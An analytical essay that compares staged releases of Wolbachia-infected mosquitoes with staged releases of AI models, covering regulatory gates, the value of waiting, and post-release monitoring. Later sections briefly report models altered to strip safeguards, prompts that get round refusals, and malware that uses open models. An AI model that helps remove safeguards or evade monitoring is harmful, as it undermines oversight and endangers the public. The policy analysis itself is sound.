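In the field cages, *w*Mel spread from 65% of the mosquitoes to nearly all of them within a few generations. But uninfected mosquitoes could not fly in from surrounding areas, so the programme needed an open release to find out whether the infection would last in the wild.

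*Successful establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes populations to suppress dengue transmission* (Hoffmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2011) describes the first two release sites, Yorkeys Knob and Gordonvale, both near Cairns. Each had between 600 and 700 houses. In the month before the releases, staff emptied water from containers where mosquitoes could breed. They then released about 300,000 adult mosquitoes in total, in ten rounds at each site starting in early January 2011. Every two weeks they tested larvae from up to 320 traps per site, and where the share infected with Wolbachia was low, they doubled the number of mosquitoes released.

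At Yorkeys Knob, 98% of the larvae carried *Wolbachia* by 30 March. It spread more slowly at Gordonvale, probably because there were more wild mosquitoes there, and reached 79% on 4 April and 90% two weeks later. Turelli and Barton summarise the result as over 80% within 12 weeks, which is right for Yorkeys Knob but slightly too high for Gordonvale.

In February a resident of Yorkeys Knob fell ill with dengue, most likely caught in another town, and health officials used insecticide within 150 metres of the house. The programme stopped releasing mosquitoes in that part of town, but the share of mosquitoes there carrying Wolbachia kept rising. In this unplanned test, ordinary mosquito control did not undo the release. That was good for the programme, but it suggests that anyone who later wanted to reverse the release could find it difficult.

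Too few people in the two small towns caught dengue in any one year for researchers to tell whether the releases reduced cases. They could still test whether the bacterium limited the virus in mosquitoes collected from the wild. Frentiu, Zakir and colleagues (2014), in *Limited Dengue Virus Replication in Field-Collected Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes Infected with Wolbachia*, exposed mosquitoes from the release areas to three types of dengue virus. The virus multiplied less in these mosquitoes, and reached the head less often, than in mosquitoes without Wolbachia.

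In 2013 the programme moved into Cairns itself, where *Wolbachia* spread from two neighbourhoods but shrank in a third, the smallest. The next year the programme tried putting out containers of eggs, which takes less work than raising and releasing adults. *Establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* (Ryan, Turley and colleagues, 2020) lists seven of these trials, each covering no more than 0.17 square kilometres. Some had a container at one house in five and others at one in ten.

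The programme moved next to Townsville, where it released about 4 million mosquitoes over 28 months. It covered 66 square kilometres in four stages of 20, 18, 18 and 10 square kilometres, starting with the suburbs where dengue was most likely. O'Neill and colleagues report that releases in each first-stage suburb took 7 to 19 weeks.

The steps overlapped, and the evidence on disease came late. By the time the Yogyakarta trial reported, the programme had finished in Townsville and covered most of Niterói in Brazil. According to *Effectiveness of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments in reducing the incidence of dengue*, the Niterói releases ran from 2017 to 2019 in four zones with about 373,000 residents, after pilots in 2015 and 2016. More than half a million people in the two cities therefore had altered mosquitoes around them, probably for good, before any randomised trial had shown that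 releasing them prevented dengue.

The programme had reasons to go ahead, since the laboratory evidence was strong and a release has to be fairly large before anyone can measure its effect on disease. But if the trial had failed, those cities would have been left with a permanent change and no benefit. A stricter regulator could have allowed only the large releases that the trials needed until one trial had results.

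### A strain that failed in the field

The most useful early field trials may have been the failed releases of *w*MelPop, the life-shortening strain, which blocks viruses even better than *w*Mel. *w*MelPop had also taken over in field cages, though more slowly than *w*Mel.

*Field evaluation of the establishment potential of wmelpop Wolbachia* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes releases in Machans Beach and Babinda, near Cairns, from January 2012 and in Tri Nguyen, an island village in Vietnam, from April 2013. In Vietnam, the team paid 47 residents to remove larvae from every house twice a week for three months, and then to put out pupae at all 850 or so houses every week for 23 weeks. The infection still faded once the releases stopped, as it did in Australia.

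Dry weather probably contributed. Researchers had put the strain's invasion threshold at around 40% in the wet season, but possibly as high as 80 or 90% in the dry season. The cage experiments had not exposed that weakness, so a national programme that went straight from cages to cities with *w*MelPop would have wasted a lot of money and frustrated many people.

The failure also did little lasting damage. In July 2013 the programme returned to Babinda and Machans Beach and released *w*Mel mosquitoes for 9 to 11 weeks, and this time the infection stayed.

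### What regulators required and what the programme chose

The regulators' main role was to approve or reject each release. The Australian authority, the APVMA, issued one permit for the 2011 releases, two for *w*MelPop and two for Townsville, so a permit for a small town did not cover a city. In Vietnam, the *w*MelPop release needed approval from the review board of the national epidemiology institute and then from the health ministry's board. Brazil's research permit limited the area of early experiments, and Indonesia's research ministry had experts assess the risk before the large trial in Yogyakarta.

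The programme appears to have set most of the detailed rules itself. It chose relatively isolated towns and decided when to stop each release. In 2011 the rule was to stop once more than 70% of the mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*. Staff did not apply it very strictly, since samples from Gordonvale showed only 66 to 68% around the end of the releases. In Townsville they stopped in a suburb once the share had been above 50% for two weeks running, presumably because experience had shown that this was enough. They also planned to hold back eggs if fewer than 97% of the breeding mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*, but they never had to.

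These numbers are clear, but they all measure whether the release was working. A regulator would also want a number at which the programme had to stop because something was going wrong, and should not let the programme choose that number. The Townsville rule covered when to stop adding mosquitoes to a suburb, not whether to start releasing them in the next one.

Permits for several small releases can also amount to approval of a large one. Turelli and Barton calculate that a programme needs to cover only 20 to 30% of a city, because the infected patches would grow and join up within a few years. A regulator that approves releases in a quarter of a city should therefore assume that the infection will spread to the rest.

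### The WHO's four phases

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more formal version of these steps for genetically modified mosquitoes. It does not formally cover *Wolbachia*, which leaves the mosquito's genes alone, but it was written for much the same problem. The WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends four phases:

1. Laboratory studies, followed by larger indoor cages.
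2. Outdoor cages, a small release in an isolated place, or both.
3. Open releases of increasing size, which first measure effects on mosquitoes and later effects on disease.
4. Use as a public health measure, with continued checks on safety and effectiveness.

A national authority has to approve each move to the next phase. The WHO wants researchers to define which results would justify going on ("go") and which would not ("no-go"). Trials that measure disease should have a board of independent experts who can recommend stopping early. GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* adds that the communities hosting a trial also have to agree, and that researchers may need to repeat a phase before they move on.

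The *Wolbachia* programme fits this scheme fairly well up to 2013. Its field cages and two isolated towns correspond to the second phase, and the Cairns neighbourhoods to the start of the third. The releases in Townsville and Niterói fit less well, because they were as large as fourth-phase programmes and began before the third phase had produced its main result.

The WHO makes an exception, more relevant to AI, for gene drives that a handful of escaped insects could spread. It says that separate phases may not be possible after the laboratory, and that testing is better understood as a series of expanding releases. Putting mosquitoes with such a drive in an outdoor cage, in a region where the species lives, should require the same permission as a first release, so the strict decision comes before the insects leave the building. The WHO also suggests considering starting with a version that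 dies out by itself, to gain experience.

### What makes a stage work

A small early release is useful only if it stays small, so that people can still decide against a large one, and if it shows what a large one would do.

*Wolbachia* has the first property because of its threshold. In 2011 infected mosquitoes turned up in Holloways Beach, 1.86 kilometres from the nearest release site, and in Trinity Park, just over a kilometre away. Hoffmann and colleagues expected the local mosquitoes to swamp them. This seems to have happened, because the programme released infected mosquitoes in both suburbs itself in 2017. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* reports that researchers in the first Yogyakarta study found single infected mosquitoes in the untreated areas on 11 occasions, but the infection never became established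 there.

The two properties conflict, because a patch small enough to die out reveals little about a permanent release. The programme addressed this by choosing small towns with few mosquitoes nearby, where the infection could spread through the whole local mosquito population but not much further. Isolation is never perfect, though, and in Australia the rabbit virus escaped from its island trial.

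Published weights lack the first property, so they resemble the gene drives for which the WHO abandons separate phases. A developer that wants to start small has to change something other than the number of copies. Developers have tried at least three ways of doing this: publishing weaker versions first, giving the files only to approved people, and keeping the files private while letting people use the model.

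### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company had trained the model in four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

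OpenAI and several outside groups used the nine months for research. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

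The last step roughly doubled the model's size but raised its credibility score only slightly, so the third version was a reliable guide to the fourth. If the score had jumped, OpenAI could still have withheld the full model. But staging works this way only if abilities grow smoothly with size. If the largest model had been able to do something the others could not do at all, nobody would have learned that from the smaller ones.

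The lack of misuse is weaker evidence, because a propagandist had little reason to build an operation around the smaller models when a better one was due within months. The smaller models could not be recalled either, so OpenAI was relying on their weakness to limit the harm.

OpenAI only partly controlled how long the process lasted, because it had no way to make others wait. In June an undergraduate announced that he had reproduced the full model, then decided not to publish it. In August two researchers from Brown University, using free cloud computing, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats staged release as dependent on coordination between laboratories.

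OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was not pointless, even though the model turned out to be fairly harmless. Nobody knew that in February 2019, the delay held other researchers back by a few months, and the studies produced some useful methods. But the delay could not have given the world much more than those few months to prepare.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to limit who received the model weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case and only for non-commercial research.

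About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan, so anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. In mid-March a team at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The leak does not seem to have caused any disaster, and it helped many researchers who had not been on Meta's list. But the restricted stage lasted a week, because Meta had given complete copies to many people, any one of whom could end the restriction for everybody. Careful vetting lowers the chance that a particular recipient will leak the model, but if 500 recipients each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is still about 39%.

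A regulator should therefore treat giving a model's weights to outsiders as the first step of a full release, much as the WHO treats outdoor cages for the most invasive gene drives. Researchers who need to examine a model's internals can often do so on the developer's computers or on a few well-guarded machines. This is less convenient for them, and it lets the developer refuse research that might embarrass it, so a regulator might want to decide who gets access.

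### A head start for defenders

Hosted access is the only one of the three approaches that a developer can reliably end. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Claude Mythos Preview, was a hosted-access stage. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time to fix it before telling the public.

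OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages mainly to learn about the model. Project Glasswing was meant to change the conditions the model would enter, by letting defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The mosquito programme's staff did something slightly similar when they emptied water containers before the first releases, although their aim was to reduce competition for the new mosquitoes.

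The benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix in that time. Finding a flaw is usually quicker than fixing it, because someone has to write and test a repair and then thousands of organisations have to install it, including hospitals and small firms with hardly any technical staff. Most of the flaws may still be open after a fixed wait of three months, so a developer can better judge when to publish by tracking how many have been repaired. The developer also has to choose which defenders get early access. Large companies are easy to vet, but volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone depends on, so leaving them out protects the wider public less well.

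### Stages without gates

Thinking Machines proposes combining several of these ideas. A model would move towards publication through wider and wider access:

1. **Limited hosted access**, for defenders who look for weaknesses and prepare for misuse.
2. **Wider monitored access**, which lets the provider see how the public tries to misuse the model while it can still step in.
3. **Vetted fine-tuning** on the provider's computers, so that defenders can build their own tools. The winning team in a US government competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
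4. **Published weights**, if the evidence supports it.

Vetted safety researchers would also get access to the model's inner workings during these stages. The company does not treat the order as fixed, and a model might never reach the last stage. At each point the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supports. A model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough once defences improve.

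This is a sensible plan, and it suits weights better than GPT-2's or LLaMA's staging because every step before the last can be reversed. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through a product called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends. That doesn't justify rejecting the stage, but someone other than the company should judge how well it works.

The plan's weakness is that it defines stages but not the criteria for moving between them. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes in the model should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. It intends to publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, two developers could follow the plan in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

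A gate can be simple. The Townsville rule of 50% for two weeks fits in one line, and anyone with the trap results could check it. For a model that is good at hacking, a developer might commit to publishing only if outside testers could not get it to score above a fixed limit, even after altering it, and if software makers had repaired nine-tenths of the serious flaws the model found during early access. Experts should debate the exact numbers, but the most important thing is for the developer to write them down before it sees the results and knows which numbers would let it publish.

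The checks between stages also have to be quick. Thinking Machines points out that AI improves so fast that lessons from a slow stage may be out of date before anyone can use them. The mosquito programme, by contrast, took two years to move from its first towns to the middle of Cairns and lost little except time.

### What hosted stages cannot reveal

Hosted access has the first property of a good stage, because the provider can shut it down, but it has less of the second. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a model on somebody's own computer is hard or impossible to monitor. People who plan serious misuse therefore have a good reason to wait until the model is published. If a provider sees very little serious misuse in six months of hosted access, the model may be safe, or those people may be waiting.

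Developers also learn little about tampering from hosted use. A provider that offers fine-tuning can reject suspicious training data, which is the right thing to do, but then it doesn't learn what that data would have done to the model. The developer has to find that out by attacking its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, thousands of strangers with unlimited time will try things that a small team did not think of.

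Publication also shifts the cost of hardware from the provider, which owns it during the hosted stage, to the users. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 in total. Few criminals would buy that much equipment, though they could rent it. But people learn to compress large models or train small ones on their answers, and the same researchers note that a small model trained on the answers of one of DeepSeek's could run on a personal computer. A hosted trial does not show how soon people will be able to run a version of the model on cheaper hardware.

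In one respect, hosted access may make a model look more dangerous than its weights would be at first. People with no technical skill, including those who want to do harm, can easily use a chat page but not a file of weights. This difference lasts only until somebody builds a simple program around the file, which takes days for a popular model.

The hosted stage is good at revealing mistakes and casual misuse, such as bad medical advice, prompts that get round the model's refusals, or uses the developer had not expected. It reveals little about what a patient, well-equipped attacker would do in private. A regulator should therefore give a clean record in hosted use a lot of weight when judging the risk of mistakes and casual misuse, but very little when judging the risk from such an attacker.

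### The value of waiting

A stage that reveals only part of the danger can still be worth the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why with the example of an owner deciding whether to develop a natural area. The owner can wait and build later, but cannot get the wild land back after building. If the owner expects to learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open is worth something in itself, even to a person who does not mind taking risks. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect.

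Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a release is harmless and brings benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and causes a loss of 500. On average, releasing now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

The regulator could ask for a trial stage first. The trial does no harm, but the delay reduces the benefits from 100 to 90. If the release is harmful, the trial reveals this with probability d, and the regulator then stops it. The average value is now

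0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 500 = 31 + 50d.

If a trial catches half of all harmful releases (d = 0.5), this is 56, compared with 40 for releasing now. Waiting is better whenever d is more than 0.18, so even a trial that misses four out of five harmful releases is better than releasing now.

The result depends on the release being irreversible. If the regulator could recall a harmful release after a loss of only 50, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. Even a perfect trial is worth only 81, so the regulator should skip it and fix problems as they appear. Most software companies work this way, which is right for most software.

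False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, and a regulator that halts a release at every odd result can lose the whole benefit of a trial. If the trial that catches half of the harmful releases also wrongly stops one harmless release in ten, its value falls from 56 to about 48. If it wrongly stops one in five, its value falls to just under 40, and the regulator would do slightly better to release now.

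### When a rival does not wait

So far the example assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. For AI models that is often doubtful, because another developer may publish something equally dangerous. Let q be the probability that a rival causes the same harm anyway after the regulator has stopped a harmful release. Stopping it then helps only with probability 1 − q, and the value of the trial becomes

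31 + 50d(1 − q).

Waiting is better than releasing now only if d(1 − q) is more than 0.18. If d = 0.5 and a rival causes the same harm 80% of the time (q = 0.8), d(1 − q) is 0.1. Waiting is then worth 36 and releasing now is worth 40, so the trial is a mistake even though it is as good at finding harm as before.

| Chance that the trial detects harm (d) | No rival (q = 0) | q = 0.4 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
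| 0.25 | 43.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 46 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 58 | 40 |

When a rival is that likely to cause the harm, running a trial first is no better than releasing now, even if the trial detects nine out of ten harmful releases.

For the mosquitoes, q was close to zero because nobody else was about to release *Wolbachia* in Gordonvale, so the programme could take its time. For an AI model, q depends on how far the model is ahead of public ones. If several public models can already do the same things, a long trial mostly delays the benefits. If the model is well ahead, q is low at first and rises as others catch up, so the trial should happen early and end before they do.

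Developers also have a reason to exaggerate q, because a company that wants to publish finds it convenient to believe that somebody else will publish anyway. Each company that acts on this belief makes it more likely to be true for the rest. A regulator should ask for evidence, such as a rival that already hosts a similar model and has said it will publish the weights. GPT-2 shows that such rivals exist, but also that they can decide not to publish, as the undergraduate did.

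The example also leaves out the purpose of Project Glasswing, which was to make the harm smaller. Suppose that defenders use the trial stage to prepare, so that a harmful model causes a loss of 300 instead of 500, whoever publishes it. Keep the pessimistic case, in which the trial detects half of harmful releases and a rival causes the harm anyway 80% of the time. A harmful model then reaches the public 90% of the time, and the trial is worth

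0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 300 = 54.

That is well above 40, even though the regulator can hardly prevent anything. Software repairs also protect people from a rival's model, so giving defenders a head start is still useful even when refusing the release would not be. When competitors are close behind, a regulator should spend less of the trial stage deciding whether to allow the release and more of it getting the repairs done before somebody publishes.

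## Monitoring after release and acting on what is found

After a full release, a regulator can still find out whether the release is working or doing harm. Mosquito programmes use traps, laboratory tests and doctors' reports of dengue cases, and they can often respond to a bad result by releasing more mosquitoes. Published weights are harder to monitor because most people use them where developers and regulators cannot see. The developer also cannot change the copies that people already have.

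### Traps, tests and dengue reports

In north Queensland, Ryan and colleagues caught adult mosquitoes in electric traps, which they emptied every week during releases and every week or two afterwards. They picked out the *Aedes aegypti* and tested them for *Wolbachia* DNA. In September 2018 the laboratory switched to a test that changes colour after half an hour at 65°C, so staff can read the result by eye.

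The programme used fewer traps per square kilometre as it covered more ground. It had between 27 and 160 until 2014, 8 in 2015 and 4 from 2016. Fewer traps cost less but catch fewer mosquitoes, which makes each estimate less certain. If 16 of 20 trapped mosquitoes carry *Wolbachia*, the best estimate for the neighbourhood is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

*Effectiveness of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments in reducing the incidence of dengue* reports that the programme in Niterói, Brazil, waited for three checks in a row before acting on the results. Staff released more mosquitoes where the infected share was below 40% in three consecutive checks, starting at least four weeks after releases ended. They chose 40% because earlier estimates put the invasion threshold around there. About 30% of the original release area needed more mosquitoes. Where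 the share was above 60% in three consecutive checks, staff could remove half the traps to save money.

Health authorities collect the evidence on disease. Australian doctors and laboratories must report every confirmed or suspected case of dengue, and health staff then ask patients where they have travelled, to distinguish those who caught it locally from those who caught it abroad. Brazil's reports are less precise. Of the dengue cases reported in Niterói from 2015 to 2020, only one had laboratory confirmation. Some of the others were presumably different fevers, which would make the releases look less effective than they were.

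### Who watches for thirty years

Murray and colleagues write that the possible harms of the Australian release "need to be monitored over the next 30 years", or until about 2041 for the first two towns. In Indonesia, Buchori and colleagues advise the programme to follow new research so that it can respond immediately if a risk grows. Neither group says in its assessment who should pay for this.

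The programme's own trapping was much shorter. In most places, staff collected mosquitoes regularly for 2 to 18 months after the releases, then put traps back for a week or two every 6 to 12 months. In Charters Towers, they removed the traps three weeks after the last release. An organisation that depends on grants would find it hard to promise much more monitoring.

Dengue reporting will continue whatever happens to the programme, because the state needs it. The reports would probably reveal a serious failure, but they cover only some of the harms on CSIRO's list. Neither traps nor case reports show whether residents have stopped emptying water containers, the highest-rated hazard, or whether *Wolbachia* has moved into another insect.

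Unexpected effects are the hardest to plan for. Naegeli, Bresson and colleagues (2020), in *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, checked whether Europe's guidance on modified insects would also work for gene drives. They judged what it covered adequate, except for the part on general surveillance, which means looking for effects nobody predicted. A regulator could require the applicant to pay into a monitoring fund before the release, so a public agency could take samples every few years even if the programme had closed.

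### What the traps found in north Queensland

*Wolbachia* has lasted well in the first two towns. Over more than eight years, an average of 94.7% of mosquitoes at Yorkeys Knob and 95.4% at Gordonvale carried it.

Local dengue nearly disappeared from the release areas around Cairns. Ryan and colleagues estimate a 96% reduction (95% confidence interval 84% to 99%). Their study compared dengue before and after the releases in areas that were not chosen at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Yogyakarta trial. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the virus had many chances to spread. Travellers brought in more dengue over the years, and earlier outbreaks had caused 450 local cases in 2003 and 776 in 2009.

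Through monitoring, staff also found a failure they could repair. In a small part of Bungalow, a Cairns suburb, the share of mosquitoes infected with Wolbachia reached only 50% after nine weeks of egg releases and later fell below 10%. The programme released eggs again the following year for 16 weeks, and the infection became established.

Later checks also showed that the highway beside Gordonvale had only delayed the spread of *Wolbachia* into Pyramid Estate by several years, though it had earlier seemed to prevent it. About a tenth of the mosquitoes there carried *Wolbachia* up to January 2015. The share had reached 50% when staff checked in 2017 and was above 80% from early 2018, although the programme had never released mosquitoes there. *Wolbachia* also eventually became established in Westcourt, the neighbourhood where the infected area had shrunk, but by then the programme was releasing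 mosquitoes in nearby streets.

The spread into Pyramid Estate was welcome, since residents presumably got some protection from dengue without a release there. But it would have been a serious problem if a regulator had approved the release on condition that Wolbachia stayed on one side of the road. A regulator that relies on a barrier should keep traps on the far side for much longer than four years, and decide beforehand what to do if the share of infected mosquitoes there starts to rise.

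### Two Brazilian cities

The programme released *w*Mel mosquitoes from 2017 to 2019 in Niterói and Rio de Janeiro, which face each other across a bay. Early results were patchy in both cities, but the cities' results have since diverged.

| | Niterói | Rio de Janeiro |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes released | About 34 million | 67 million |
| Early share with *Wolbachia* | Over 80% in the first zone, mostly 40–70% in the next two | 32% on average |
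| Early reduction in dengue | 69% | 38% |
| Early reduction in chikungunya | 56% | 10% |
| Later share with *Wolbachia* | At least 95% | Still low |

The early Niterói study could not fully explain why *Wolbachia* spread slowly at first. Staff had released adult mosquitoes from moving vehicles, which spreads them less evenly than putting out containers of eggs. Security problems often interrupted the work, and uninfected eggs laid before the releases probably kept hatching. Dengue still fell substantially. Once 20 to 40% of a neighbourhood's mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia*, higher levels were associated with only slightly less dengue. That is surprising, but people also catch dengue outside their own neighbourhood, and the local *Wolbachia* figures are unreliable because they are based on small numbers of trapped mosquitoes.

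The infection then kept spreading. *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases* reports that four years after the releases, at least 95% of the mosquitoes carried *Wolbachia* and dengue was 89% lower. By 2023 the programme had also released mosquitoes in a fifth zone, apparently the area that had served as the comparison. That was good for its residents, but it leaves researchers without an untreated part of the city for comparison.

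Rio also had good monitoring. *Climate and landscape features associated with successful Wolbachia replacement* describes a network of 1,168 traps that staff checked every two weeks during the releases. *Large-scale releases and establishment of wMel Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* reports that the share of mosquitoes infected ranged from about 30% in some neighbourhoods to more than 80% in others. The city's average of 32% was close to the estimated threshold for self-sustaining spread, so the infection could have either spread or died out.

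*The long-term persistence of the wMel strain in Rio de Janeiro* reports that the programme suspended releases from 2020 to early 2023, after covering about 7% of the city's area. Between August 2021 and December 2023, researchers caught more than 50,000 mosquitoes in 12 of the neighbourhoods. *Wolbachia introgression in Rio de Janeiro remains at sub-optimal levels* finds that the infection had not recovered 30 months after it declined. Trapping had detected the decline, but for most of that time the programme was not releasing the mosquitoes that might have reversed it.

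Larvicide, which health workers put in water to kill young mosquitoes, is a likely cause. It kills larvae with and without *Wolbachia*, but uninfected eggs from earlier seasons may survive and hatch later. Experts quoted by The Straits Times say that *Wolbachia* could work alongside pesticides and other controls, but Rio's experience suggests that combining them takes some planning. A city could pause larviciding in release areas while the infection becomes established, unless there is an outbreak, and then release more mosquitoes where traps show a low share of infected mosquitoes.

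### Heat and a changing virus

Hot weather can also reduce the share of mosquitoes infected with *Wolbachia*. Laboratory studies cited in the early Niterói paper found that at high but realistic temperatures, infected mothers pass on *Wolbachia* less reliably and infected males cause less cytoplasmic incompatibility. At one site in Vietnam, the infected share fell from over 90% to about 24% in the hot season.

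The threshold is p̂ = s_f / s_h, so if heat halves s_h, the strength of incompatibility, the threshold doubles, for example from 20% to 40%. It rises further if mothers also fail to pass Wolbachia to some of their young. A neighbourhood well above the threshold in the cool season can therefore be below it a few months later.

A programme can release more mosquitoes after the hot season or put egg containers in the shade. It could also use a strain that tolerates heat better, such as *w*AlbB, which researchers have established in parts of Kuala Lumpur. But males with *w*AlbB are incompatible with females that carry *w*Mel, so a city that already has *w*Mel would have to plan the switch carefully.

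The dengue virus could also adapt, though CSIRO's experts thought this unlikely to make dengue worse. Koh, Audsley and colleagues (2019) tested for adaptation in *Sustained Wolbachia-mediated blocking of dengue virus isolates* by repeatedly growing the virus in mosquito cells infected with *w*Mel, which gave it many chances to evolve resistance. Several lines of the virus died out, and the survivors also grew less well in cells without *Wolbachia*.

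Evidence from patients supports the same conclusion. Edenborough, Supriyati and colleagues (2024) sequenced the virus from 318 people who had dengue during the Yogyakarta trial and found six genetic types. The mosquitoes protected against all six. But the trial lasted only a few years in one city, while a national programme puts pressure on the virus across a country for decades. Brazil should therefore keep sequencing dengue viruses from patients in areas where a high share of mosquitoes carry *Wolbachia*. If one type becomes unusually common there, health authorities could rely more heavily on other controls again while researchers look for a *Wolbachia* strain to replace *w*Mel.

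### When the next applicant arrives

An established release also affects what anyone can do later in the same place. In 2025 Oxitec applied to sell genetically modified *Aedes aegypti* in Queensland, where the *Wolbachia* releases had by then covered about 300 square kilometres and more than 300,000 people. Oxitec's males carry a gene that kills their daughters before adulthood. Their sons survive and pass the gene on, so repeated releases reduce the number of females.

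*Wolbachia* passes only through females, so a method that removes females could in principle remove *Wolbachia* too. Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator examined this possibility in its *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Plan (Consultation version) for DIR 207* (2025). When a modified male mates with a female that carries *Wolbachia*, only sons survive, and they cannot pass the bacterium on. But modified males also mate with uninfected females, so the number of mosquitoes falls but the share that carries *Wolbachia* may not. The share might even rise, because infected females' surviving sons carry *Wolbachia* and are incompatible with uninfected females.

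The office saw that this could go wrong if the releases greatly reduced the local population, because uninfected mosquitoes from nearby could then move in and replace the ones with *Wolbachia*. It still rated the risk of more disease as negligible, because there would be few females of any kind to spread a virus.

That reasoning is sound while Oxitec's releases continue, but it is weaker if they stop. Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 mosquitoes, all with *Wolbachia*, and 40 uninfected ones arrive. The infected share falls only to 96%. If Oxitec's males have reduced the population to 10, the same 40 arrivals cut the share to 20%, which may be below the threshold. If the company then stopped selling its mosquitoes, the population could grow back without *Wolbachia*. The office did expect numbers to recover after a single release, but that is a different case.

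An earlier release of incompatible males is reassuring. In 2017 and 2018 the Debug project, run by the technology company Verily, released about 3 million *w*AlbB males at three places in and around Innisfail, where *w*Mel was still becoming established. In one place, an average of about 62% of mosquitoes carried *w*Mel during the releases. That share later recovered, and the average across all three places was 94%. A longer or more intensive campaign could have a larger effect, so a regulator could reasonably ask a company like Oxitec to monitor *Wolbachia* and to pay for new releases of *w*Mel mosquitoes if the share fell.

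By law, the gene technology regulator could consider harm from the genetic modification, but not whether Oxitec's method was better than *Wolbachia* or whether Queensland needed both. One adviser pointed out that *Wolbachia* had already helped to end local dengue transmission. The regulator's office replied that effectiveness was a matter for the APVMA, which had not yet received an application.

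The public consultation ran from 14 May to 7 July 2025, and some responses raised concerns about existing dengue control. Oxitec then withdrew its application, so the regulator made no decision, according to the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Consultation on the commercial release of a genetically modified (GM) mosquito strain* (2025). The next applicant will face the same question, because the *Wolbachia* will still be present.

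### What can be seen of a published model

The most obvious figure to monitor for an open-weight model is its download count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The data show which models are popular and how the market is changing, including the rise of Chinese developers in 2025.

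Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so the total can include thousands of requests from one company's servers but misses copies that people share with each other. Estimating use from downloads is like estimating the number of mosquitoes living in a town from the number of eggs a factory shipped.

Altered versions of a model can be monitored only if people publish them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj found 8,608 published collections of files for models that people had changed to weaken their safeguards. The 20 models he tested complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. The 20 most popular publishers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, so a hosting site could reach most casual users by dealing with a small number of accounts.

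Researchers can occasionally see models running on other people's machines. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a program for using open models, and could be reached from the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, so the researchers mostly saw machines whose owners had changed that setting, perhaps by mistake. Nobody can count the properly configured machines from outside.

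Mosquito traps catch a rough sample of the whole local population, but there is no such sample of people who use open weights, and those with something to hide are the least likely to be seen.

### Tracing misuse to a model

Investigators can sometimes identify the model used in a crime. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software, now known as LameHug, that attackers had emailed to government officials. The software used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. The investigators could name the model because the software sent its requests to Hugging Face's servers. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, investigators might have found only the server's address in the software.

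The next month the security company ESET found a program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The program's code included the model's name. ESET had no evidence of real attacks, and researchers at New York University soon explained that they had built the program as an experiment. Specialists had the whole program but had not been able to tell that academics had made it.

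Other kinds of misuse leave less evidence. A threatening letter or a cloned voice on the telephone rarely carries the name of the model that made it, and a developer's watermark may not survive changes to the model. The few confirmed cases are therefore a poor guide to how common misuse is.

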